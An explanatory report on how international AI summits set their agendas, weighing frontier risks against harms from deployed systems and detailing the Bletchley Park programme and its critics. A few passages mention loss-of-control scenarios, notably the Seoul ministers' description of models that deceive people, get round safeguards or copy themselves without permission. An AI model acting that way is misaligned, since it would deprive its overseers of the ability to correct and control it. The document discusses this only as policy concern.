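# What international AI summits put on their agendas: frontier risks, wider social issues, and how the choice is made

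## What are the international AI summits, and what is the dispute about their agendas?

The international AI summits are meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence with one another and with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since. Switzerland will host the next one in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

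The dispute about the agendas began at the first summit. Britain focused its programme on dangers from the most capable AI systems, but some participants responded that AI's wider social effects might also be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Later hosts gave more room to jobs, access, investment, culture and development, and other critics then complained that the added topics had diluted what made the British summit unusual among the many diplomatic meetings on AI. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw some merit in this criticism in *The AI Seoul Summit*.

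The table lists the four summits held so far and the one being prepared. The Paris themes are those Laura Caroli picked out in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The New Delhi motto comes from the preamble to the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), and the Geneva theme comes from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

| Date | Host | Official name | Stated theme |
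|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Managing the risks of frontier AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom (Seoul and online) | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Innovation and investment, culture, environmental sustainability, access for all |
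| 18–19 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

Sources differ on the dates of the New Delhi summit. NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government page, gives 18 and 19 February, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 16 to 21 February, which covers the whole week's event.

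Several other gatherings have similar names but are not part of the series. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists several from mid-2026 alone, including the AI for Good Global Summit, which a UN agency runs, and China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which also met in Geneva, is the easiest to confuse with the coming Swiss summit. All 193 UN member states have a place in that dialogue, whereas governments attend the summits at a host's invitation.

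### What a summit can and cannot do

Most large international conferences have an organisation behind them. Governments conclude a treaty, which sets up a secretariat (a permanent office with its own staff) to convene the meetings. The yearly UN climate conferences work like this. The AI summits, however, began before there was any formal institution behind them, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a policy memo from shortly before the Paris meeting. Eighteen months later, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat.

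Because no treaty governs the summits, they have no fixed membership. Britain's summit brought together 28 countries, including Britain, and the European Union, while France's drew participants from more than 100 countries. A government that dislikes a text can decline to sign it and still take part in the next summit. The United States declined to sign the Paris statement and then endorsed the New Delhi one, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but it is not listed among the signatories of the Seoul texts reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

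The best-known product of a summit is its declaration, which governments endorse but which does not legally bind them. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve", but they set no penalties and no duty to report. The wording in New Delhi was weaker still, judging by a draft of 10 February 2026, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Each of the draft's seven thematic sections describes its initiatives as voluntary, and in six of them governments do little more than "take note" of them. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* also describes the final text as voluntary and non-binding. Such light obligations make joining easy. New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration almost a year after the summit, and more countries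 joined the New Delhi declaration after its adoption, which is probably one reason why published counts of its endorsers range from 88 to 91.

Companies make promises at summits as well. At Seoul, 16 firms agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish and follow frameworks for managing severe risks, and more had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These promises are voluntary. Four leading developers had earlier agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give Britain's AI safety institute (the government body that tests advanced models) the access they had agreed to. The Bletchley summit had created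 no means of compelling them. Several participants there had already suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, but only legislatures can provide one.

Summits also commission work, and the main example is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. The governments at Bletchley asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Its advisory panel has members from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), but the experts had full discretion over the content. That independence gives the report a standing that a negotiated text lacks, but it also means that no government has to act on the findings.

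Summits bring heads of government, ministers and the chiefs of rival companies together on a fixed date, and the attendees like to have something to announce. At Bletchley, Britain detailed its plans for an AI safety institute, and by the end of the Seoul meeting Japan, South Korea and Canada had said they would set up their own. National governments made and funded those decisions themselves, so it is debatable how much credit the summits deserve. Switzerland is not planning to change this model. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the aim as "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches".

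### The terms of the debate

The working definition of *frontier AI* comes from the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the scoping paper for Bletchley. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's briefing, gives nearly the same definition for Seoul. One example is the newest model behind a leading chatbot, which can write software, draft a letter and explain a chemistry paper. The category changes as newer models overtake older ones, so a model from the frontier of 2023 has long since dropped out of it, although its abilities have not changed.

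*Narrow AI* is AI built for one or a few tasks. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, can't use what it learned from CVs to read an X-ray.

A *deployed system* is one that the public, firms or governments already use, whether or not it is at the frontier. For example, a housing office might use a program to rank its waiting list. At Bletchley, the governments noted that AI was already being used in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice.

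*Frontier risks* are severe harms that people expect mainly from the most capable models. The British paper singled out misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. A model could be misused, for example, to help a small group without specialist training produce a biological weapon. The ministers at Seoul were more specific about loss of control than the British paper had been. They wrote of models that evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission.

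*Broad issues* are the wider social and economic questions: bias, disinformation, jobs, energy use, access, and unequal benefits. A hiring tool that marks down qualified women because its makers trained it on a firm's past decisions is an example of bias. This loose category includes both harms that AI already does to people and benefits that people do not yet get from it, which causes much of the confusion about summit agendas.

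### Three choices that the debate runs together

The host of a summit has at least three decisions to make about the agenda, though arguments about the agendas often treat them as a single choice between safety and everything else. The first is whether to discuss systems at the frontier or those already in use. The second is whether to focus on rare and severe harms or on common ones that are happening now. The third is how much of the programme to give to risks and how much to opportunities.

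A chatbot that runs on a frontier model and has millions of users is both a frontier system and a deployed system, so a summit could not exclude it by limiting the agenda to either category. The chatbot might wrongly tell a tenant that she has no right to appeal against an eviction. That is an everyday harm, but such errors may add up to a large harm across millions of users. If its safeguards fail, the same chatbot might guide someone through making a pathogen, which would be a rare and severe harm. It might also teach algebra to a child whose school has no mathematics teacher, which would suit a session on opportunities.

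The categories also overlap because narrow systems can be dangerous, so Britain included a small number of them in the scope of the Bletchley summit. A program built only to design toxic molecules would presumably qualify. Governments have acknowledged the overlap in their own texts. At Bletchley, they expressed concern that frontier systems might amplify disinformation, which is usually classed as a broader social issue. The Seoul ministers wanted to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those from the deployment and use of "current and frontier" models.

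People treat the three choices as one because hosts have tended to make them together. Bletchley focused on frontier systems, severe harms and risks. According to Caroli, writing for CSIS, Paris turned from safety towards adoption, and from managing risk towards optimism. But a host can change one choice without changing the others. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* distinguishes a summit that covers only advanced AI but adds its benefits, citing Seoul as a precedent, from one that also covers questions not specific to advanced AI, as Paris did.

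A campaigner who wanted the Bletchley summit to discuss discrimination and a government that wants a summit to attract investors are both asking for a "broader" agenda, but the campaigner wants more attention to harm and the government may well want less. Caroli describes President Macron of France and the US administration as agreeing, at Paris, on playing down "rights and risks" in favour of opportunity. That kind of shift takes time away from discussing biased hiring tools as well as biological weapons. So a summit's move away from frontier risks is not, by itself, evidence that it did more about the harms of systems already in use.

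### Why a place on the programme matters

In principle, governments can work on all of this at once. As the participants at Bletchley said, addressing frontier risks does not exclude addressing existing harms. That is plainly right for a government with many departments and a whole year, but a summit has much less time. The Seoul leaders met in a single virtual session. The next day, an all-day AI Global Forum ran at the same time and in the same location as the ministers' meeting, with mostly the same participants, who had to divide their time between the two. Around the Paris summit, there were about 100 side events outside the official programme over some ten days.

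Some side events at the Paris summit discussed loss of control at length, but side events do not produce the declaration. Caroli found that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents while discussion of it continued outside the main proceedings. A place on the official programme does not guarantee a place in those documents, since "Trust, safety and security" was one of the summit's five official workstreams, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes.

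Still, declarations tend to follow summit programmes. The New Delhi declaration is built on the summit's seven pillars. The Bletchley declaration is a partial exception, because governments included a paragraph on bias, privacy and manipulated content, which were outside the summit's main focus, and called all these issues "critically important". But the declaration's only itemised agenda for future work has two items, and both concern frontier risk.

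## How did the Bletchley Park summit divide its programme?

Britain set the scope of the Bletchley summit well before it opened on 1 November 2023. It announced five objectives on 4 September and explained them in a scoping paper, which it first published on 25 September and last updated on 31 October.

The paper defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating physical, psychological or economic harms from AI, whether to one person or the whole world. This definition would easily cover a biased hiring tool. But the UK government limited the summit to the harms it thought most likely to arise at the frontier, and gave priority to misuse and loss of control. Misuse included biological attacks, cyber attacks and interference with critical systems.

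Four of the five objectives followed from that choice. Britain wanted a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for continuing to work on them with other countries, safety measures for individual organisations, and areas for joint research, such as testing what models can do. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world. None of the five mentioned bias, jobs or disinformation.

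Britain's small allowance for narrow AI reflected uncertainty about how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, and about whether people would use narrow systems as tools for general ones. The allowance covered narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, so a program that sorts benefit claims would presumably not have qualified, however many people it affected. Even dangerous narrow systems got little attention in the preparations. The UK government's background paper for delegates, *Frontier AI*, left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

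The government denied that it was playing down misinformation, bias and mass automation. It thought existing international processes and domestic policy could deal with them best, and it did not want the summit to duplicate that work. The processes it named were the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that supports joint projects), the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation that was negotiating a treaty on AI) and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

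This division of labour was reasonable for countries that belonged to those bodies, but many of the guests did not. Michael Frank's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by CSIS, lists nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. British officials used the limits of the existing forums to justify a new meeting on frontier AI, but those limits also weaken the case for leaving everything else to the existing forums. Kenya could raise bias or job losses at the UN, but it had no place in three of the four processes that Britain named.

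The organisers planned for about 100 participants because the venue was small and they wanted a tight focus, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, said in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 representatives came, by the UK government's count.

### Where the wider topics went

Before the summit, Britain arranged a series of events to cover the people and subjects it had left out. Four were official partner events, with the Alan Turing Institute on 11 October, the British Academy on 12 October, the trade body techUK on 17 October and the Royal Society on 25 October. Including additional meetings, there were 24 events, and ministers attended most of them.

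The discussions covered much more than the summit's programme. In its summary, the UK government reported concern about deepfakes, financial crime, discrimination, autonomous weapons, and jobs in the creative industries. Some participants worried that complicated rules would favour large technology companies over small firms. The government did not ask anyone for evidence or try to establish a common position, so the summary shows which subjects came up, but not how many people cared about each.

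Participants at the British Academy's event, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, directly criticised the summit's emphasis. They warned that focusing on speculative long-term risks could make the public doubt that anyone was attending to present ones (British Academy, *Possibilities of AI for the public good*, 2023). Delegates at the Royal Society's meeting, including the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also identified near-term risks, and the Royal Society (2023) reported that the meeting fed into the discussions at Bletchley.

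The government had promised that the outcomes of the four partner events would feed directly into its planning, but it published the summit programme on 16 October, before two of them had taken place. Those two could still influence what people said at the summit, but could hardly change which sessions it held. The British Academy's roundtable was private and the Royal Society's *Science x AI Safety* (2023) was by invitation only, although members of the public could put questions to Clifford on X and to Donelan on LinkedIn.

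Independent organisers also ran the AI Fringe, a week of side events intended to take the discussion beyond frontier safety (AI Fringe, 2023). According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups in London for the summit gathered there, at the British Library, because they were not invited to Bletchley.

### Day one: eight roundtables

After an opening plenary on 1 November, delegates attended four roundtables on risks and then four on responses. The day ended with an "AI for good" panel on education. Journalists could not attend the roundtables, but the chairs reported back in a livestream, as Computer Weekly described. The UK government also published a summary of each session, no longer than a page, in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). It discussed the summaries with the chairs and issued them as host. The participants did not negotiate the summaries, which do not show who held which view.

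| Roundtable | Chair | One point from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Models like GPT-4 make attacks slightly easier for less skilled people |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | People should not hand certain decisions to an AI system |
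| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | Governments can use their own purchasing to put good evaluation into practice |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British minister | Company safety policies must improve within months, not years |
| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation can drive innovation |
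| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should share AI's benefits in ways that narrow inequality |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, British government's chief scientific adviser | Vendors should bear the burden of proving safety |

The programme was already a little wider than the scoping paper. Misuse and loss of control each had a roundtable, as did sudden jumps in capability and the effects on society. Other British documents from the same weeks were similarly wide. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, lists societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control as the summit's focus. The background paper for delegates has a chapter on societal harms, with sections on disinformation, the labour market and bias.

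The summaries of the roundtables on loss of control and on society differ most sharply. In Teo's session on loss of control, participants found current systems "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal over time, and could do little on their own in the physical or digital world. Participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But they did not have enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models.

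Schaake's summary describes the societal risks of known frontier AI, without qualification, as "an existential threat" to democracy, human and civil rights, and fairness and equality. The two summaries do not contradict each other, because they use "existential" in different senses. Teo's group was judging whether future systems might threaten the survival of humanity, while Schaake's was judging the threat that existing systems already posed to the survival of institutions and rights.

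The group that was unsure of the danger thought stronger action might be suitable in the near term, including greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development or even a pause. The group that was sure of it mostly wanted better use of existing tools: clearer application of the rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property, known methods from online trust and safety work, and evaluations that test models in real settings. This difference makes some sense, because a government can apply existing law to a harm that is already happening but would have to prevent a loss of control beforehand.

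By the next day, the language about risks to society had softened. In its summary of the whole summit, the UK government replaced the existential threat with a suggestion that such risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat". It used firmer wording for the risks it had put first, writing that participants "recognised" misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing harms.

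The finding that systems are easy to control holds less well now, because it rested largely on the weakness of AI agents, systems that carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal without constant human direction. Britain's background paper had found that the agents of 2023 struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. In February 2026, Teo said in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026) that agents "were not a thing" at the time of Bletchley but had since taken off, and that their autonomy brought new risks. Later that year, in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026), she named loss of control among the security concerns that experts were raising. The 2023 summary had already forecast that future models would improve at planning and acting.

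### How much room society had

Only one of the four risk roundtables dealt with society, and its title limited it to "the integration of frontier AI". Software that scores job applicants, assesses benefit claims or matches faces for the police is mostly narrow AI, and no roundtable was about it. Civil society participants at the summit raised such systems in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which names software that manages workers, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometrics in migration, security and education.

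Counting roundtables makes the day look narrower than it was. Schaake, in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, recalled complaints beforehand about a narrow focus but found that the programme gave a lot of room to present-day risks, such as discrimination, disinformation and the power of companies. She chaired the roundtable on society, so she may have heard more about these risks than most delegates, but other chairs recorded similar points. Participants in Finlay's session on national policy wanted governments to address existing as well as emerging risks, and in Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* Finlay recalled their clear view that nobody should have to choose between current and future harms. The scientists in McLean's session asked for work on the risks that current models already pose.

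Jobs, however, were barely discussed at the summit, according to Schaake. They had featured in the events beforehand and in the background paper, but had no slot in the programme. They got some attention after the summit had closed, when Elon Musk told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in a public conversation that AI would eliminate a great many jobs.

Researchers at the University of Southampton took a less favourable view than Schaake, describing the focus in *After the Summit* (2023) as research on longer-term risks at the expense of known harms. That description fits the session on loss of control better than the one on misuse, where delegates discussed what GPT-4 could already do for an attacker. The programme's scope depended more on the type of system, frontier or narrow, than on whether the harm was present or future. Delegates could discuss a harm from a chatbot in 2023 in several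 sessions, but a harm from a long-running welfare algorithm had no obvious place in any.

### The declaration compared with the programme

The Bletchley Declaration covers what the programme left out. It opens with AI's opportunities, its existing uses in daily life and the significant risks of those uses, then turns to human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. Frontier AI, the summit's special focus, does not appear until the fourth paragraph.

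The declaration's commitments, however, follow the division in the scoping paper. The governments resolved to address the broad range of AI risks "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". For frontier risks, the declaration uses nearly the same phrase but adds "future international AI Safety Summits". The governments also promised to support an international research network on frontier safety, but made no similar promise for research on bias or employment. They therefore acknowledged the harms of deployed systems but, at least on paper, kept them off the next summit's agenda.

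The text also treats narrow AI much as the scoping paper did, extending the frontier category to "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A hiring tool falls outside that category, even though employment is one of the domains the governments named.

The roundtables probably had little influence on the declaration's breadth, because the governments agreed the text on the first day, while the discussions were still under way or had only just ended. Its broad opening more likely came from earlier negotiations. The text gave every government something it could support, including those with little frontier AI of their own.

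Some reports, including *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), give 29 signatory countries instead of 28 and the European Union because they count the EU as a country. The signatories also differ slightly from the expected guests. New Zealand was on the guest list but joined the declaration only later, while Chile signed without having been on the list.

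### Who was in the room

The UK government's list of expected attendees for the two days includes 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and related organisations, and seven multilateral organisations. The academic and civil society bodies include many universities, the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, and the Centre for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk. Half of the 40 industry organisations had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

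No trade union was on the list. After the first day, the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told reporters that she would like more unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits because AI was going to change workplaces and healthcare, Computer Weekly reported. Executives of medium-sized listed technology companies also complained to Axios that they had no way to take part (*Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, 2023).

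On the second day, Sunak convened a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met ministers from other countries. Three civil society representatives attended Sunak's meeting, according to Axios. One was Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, told the leaders that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices" there. She warned about the concentration of data, computing power and money in a few firms. The summit had no separate session on this issue, although McLean's group of scientists had raised it.

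Sunak had defended inviting China on the grounds that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. On day one, the vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, and China endorsed the declaration. Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list, and the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng chaired a roundtable. But there were disagreements over the open release of AI models. Wu defended it in the plenary, Henshall reported, while the summary of Zeng's roundtable stressed that it is irreversible.

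Wu was out of public view on day two. The first reports, including a Reuters story carried by Rappler, said China was absent. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), China's science ministry said the next day that Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on the Thursday. Reuters also reported that Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and that Wu was missing from the group photograph. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said on the Wednesday that China might not be suited to some sessions among like-minded countries. The University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places Wu in the closed-door leaders' meetings, but the ministry's description would also fit Donelan's parallel session. China did not join the day's agreement on testing.

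### What day two produced

Sunak's group issued that agreement as a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. This was the summit's most practical text, but fewer than half as many governments backed it as backed the declaration.

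The participants agreed that it was important to work together on testing the next generation of models, before and after release. Each government would ensure that frontier models developed in its country were externally evaluated under its own laws. Governments would share the results with other countries where the models were in use, if this was safe, and work towards common methods and standards. The tests were to cover national security, safety and "societal risks". The plan could therefore include a frontier model that discriminated on a large scale, but not a narrow hiring tool.

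The statement did not specify which models governments would test, when, or what would happen if one failed. It was also more cautious than Britain's other accounts. In the statement, the companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, while in the chair's summary from the same day, they agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. Kak welcomed the move towards outside testing but thought the consensus would stay fragile until lawmakers wrote it into national rules.

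The ministers' discussions that day were much broader, and most of the additional topics were benefits of AI. A second part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises three further roundtables. Dowden's session, on priorities up to 2028, focused on public services, medicine and skills. Donelan and the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired another on where AI was creating the greatest opportunities, from cancer diagnosis and translation to food supply chains and flood planning. Only the third, which Donelan chaired alone, gave much space to a present-day harm. Several ministers there were worried about deepfakes and disinformation in the coming year's elections. None of the three summaries mentions discrimination by hiring or welfare systems.

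Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for responsible AI in Africa. A week later, ministers reported that sum to Parliament under the fifth objective, AI for good, together with British spending on health research and AI skills (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

Participants also proposed eight more ambitious ideas, which they agreed to return to at the Korean and French summits. Several would have gone far beyond the testing statement. Under these proposals, governments might presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, test models early in training, or limit how often a system may fail or surprise its operators. The last two ideas on the list were to act against election interference and to make sure that as many people as possible benefit from AI and are protected from its harms.

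## Should a summit deal with frontier systems or with systems already in use?

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Rishi Sunak an open letter that called the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO (Cantwell-Corn, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*).

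The letter, dated 30 October 2023, objected to the summit's subject and guest list. The signatories thought the meeting was too concerned with remote "existential risks" to humanity. They wanted action on algorithms that fire workers, lenders that profile applicants by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They argued that dealing with these present harms would lay the foundations for managing future dangers, which they did not dismiss.

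### The case for the frontier

The British government's main defence was that other forums were already working on the broad issues. Michelle Donelan said on a podcast that nobody had done in-depth work on the frontier alone. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that tracks harmful automated decisions, disagreed in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, pointing out that many well-funded organisations already worked on catastrophic risk, often with links to technology companies. He added that technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main philanthropic funds spent roughly €2 million a year on AI advocacy by European civil society. He argued that governments should counterbalance interests that already have money and attention.

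Donelan and Marsh were partly talking about different things, because the number of private institutes studying the frontier does not show how much governments were discussing it with one another. The government's confidence in other forums was the weaker part of its case, since some of the summit's guests, such as Kenya, had no place in most of them. Britain was also relying on each country's domestic policy, but Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the University of Oxford, said in the university's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that researchers had already developed ways to address today's risks, and that frontier AI should not become an excuse for failing to regulate them.

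Another argument for focusing on frontier systems is that severe risks cross borders. The UK government warned that much more powerful models might soon be available to a wide range of people, including hostile ones. An open release in one country is irreversible and helps users elsewhere remove the model's safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues note. Harm from a city's benefits software, by contrast, falls mostly on people who live under the same laws as the officials using it, so their own government can fix it.

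But some present harms cross borders too. Marsh's examples include workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic material for ChatGPT, and residents of Quilicura in Chile, where a Google data centre could increase the risk of drought. The cross-border argument is a good reason to leave benefits software to national governments, but it does little to justify keeping AI companies' supply chains off a summit's agenda.

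The case for precaution is that governments should act before a severe harm occurs, even if they are unsure it will. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, makes this case most fully in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply the same reasoning when they treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one does far more harm than a false alarm.

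Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people would mean 800 expected deaths.

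One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that this reasoning could forbid almost anything, since anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Such estimates are much less solid than an engineer's knowledge of a seal, as Price partly concedes, but governments have to decide without better ones.

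Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also invoked the precautionary principle before the Paris summit, arguing that losing control of AI could be severe enough to justify preventive measures without a scientific consensus. Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, acknowledged at Bletchley that nobody in the room knew for sure how the next jumps in computing power would translate into new capabilities or harms, according to Computer Weekly.

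Precaution is a strong reason to put frontier risks on the agenda, but not to leave other subjects off it. Neither Price nor Bengio disagrees. Price wants the same community to work on short-term and long-term risks, and Bengio said he fully embraced the French organisers' aim of helping the world's majority. Precaution may also apply to systems already in use. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing AI could worsen other, familiar threats to humanity.

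Supporters of a narrow summit also argue that a bounded subject is easier to agree on. In *Breaking Down AI Safety*, Hung (2025) writes that people at wide-ranging meetings confuse different kinds of risk, talk past one another and engage only shallowly. This argument supports a summit on any narrow subject, whether frontier systems or software already used in hiring. Hung's suggestions for focused meetings include the fairness of algorithms and the privacy of training data, and Hung wants broad meetings to continue alongside them.

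### The case for systems already in use

On the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, gave a speech at the American embassy in London, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She called AI-enabled cyber attacks and biological weapons profound threats that demanded global action. She then described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father who is imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people who suffered them. She proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

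Harris wanted governments to deal with both frontier systems and those already in use. In the same speech she announced an American AI safety institute and an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies for purposes including workers' rights and preventing discrimination. But her examples of health cover and facial recognition usually involve narrow AI, which the Bletchley programme barely covered.

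The main argument for discussing systems already in use is that their harms are documented and policymakers know enough to act. AlgorithmWatch has tracked harmful decisions about welfare payments, credit scores, policing and education. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which bases its requirements on how a system is used and is stricter for uses such as welfare. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who attended the summit, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that much of the talk about existential harm did not translate into anything policymakers could do now.

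The best reply is that governments do not need a summit for problems they already know how to fix. A parliament can restrict facial recognition without consulting 27 other countries. Marsh partly supports this reply when he writes that existing harms call for closer adherence to human rights rather than innovation. He still wanted them on the agenda because he thought attention brings power. The summit helped to launch new government institutes, for instance, and he wanted their staff to consider labour, data and environmental effects as well as frontier risks. I think this is a persuasive case for widening the institutes' work, but a less persuasive one for discussing every known harm at the summit itself.

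The signatories were also concerned about representation. Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already helping to decide who gets hired and fired, yet working people were not represented. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told reporters after the roundtables that the companies' accounts of their own safety policies sounded very nice, but she compared the companies to schoolchildren marking their own homework.

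Some critics thought that companies had shaped the summit's subject. In July 2023, four leading developers launched an industry body for frontier models, which they defined as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" a "moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. His objection applies better to the companies' definition than to the British one, which also covers models that match the most advanced. Both definitions leave out older models that people still use.

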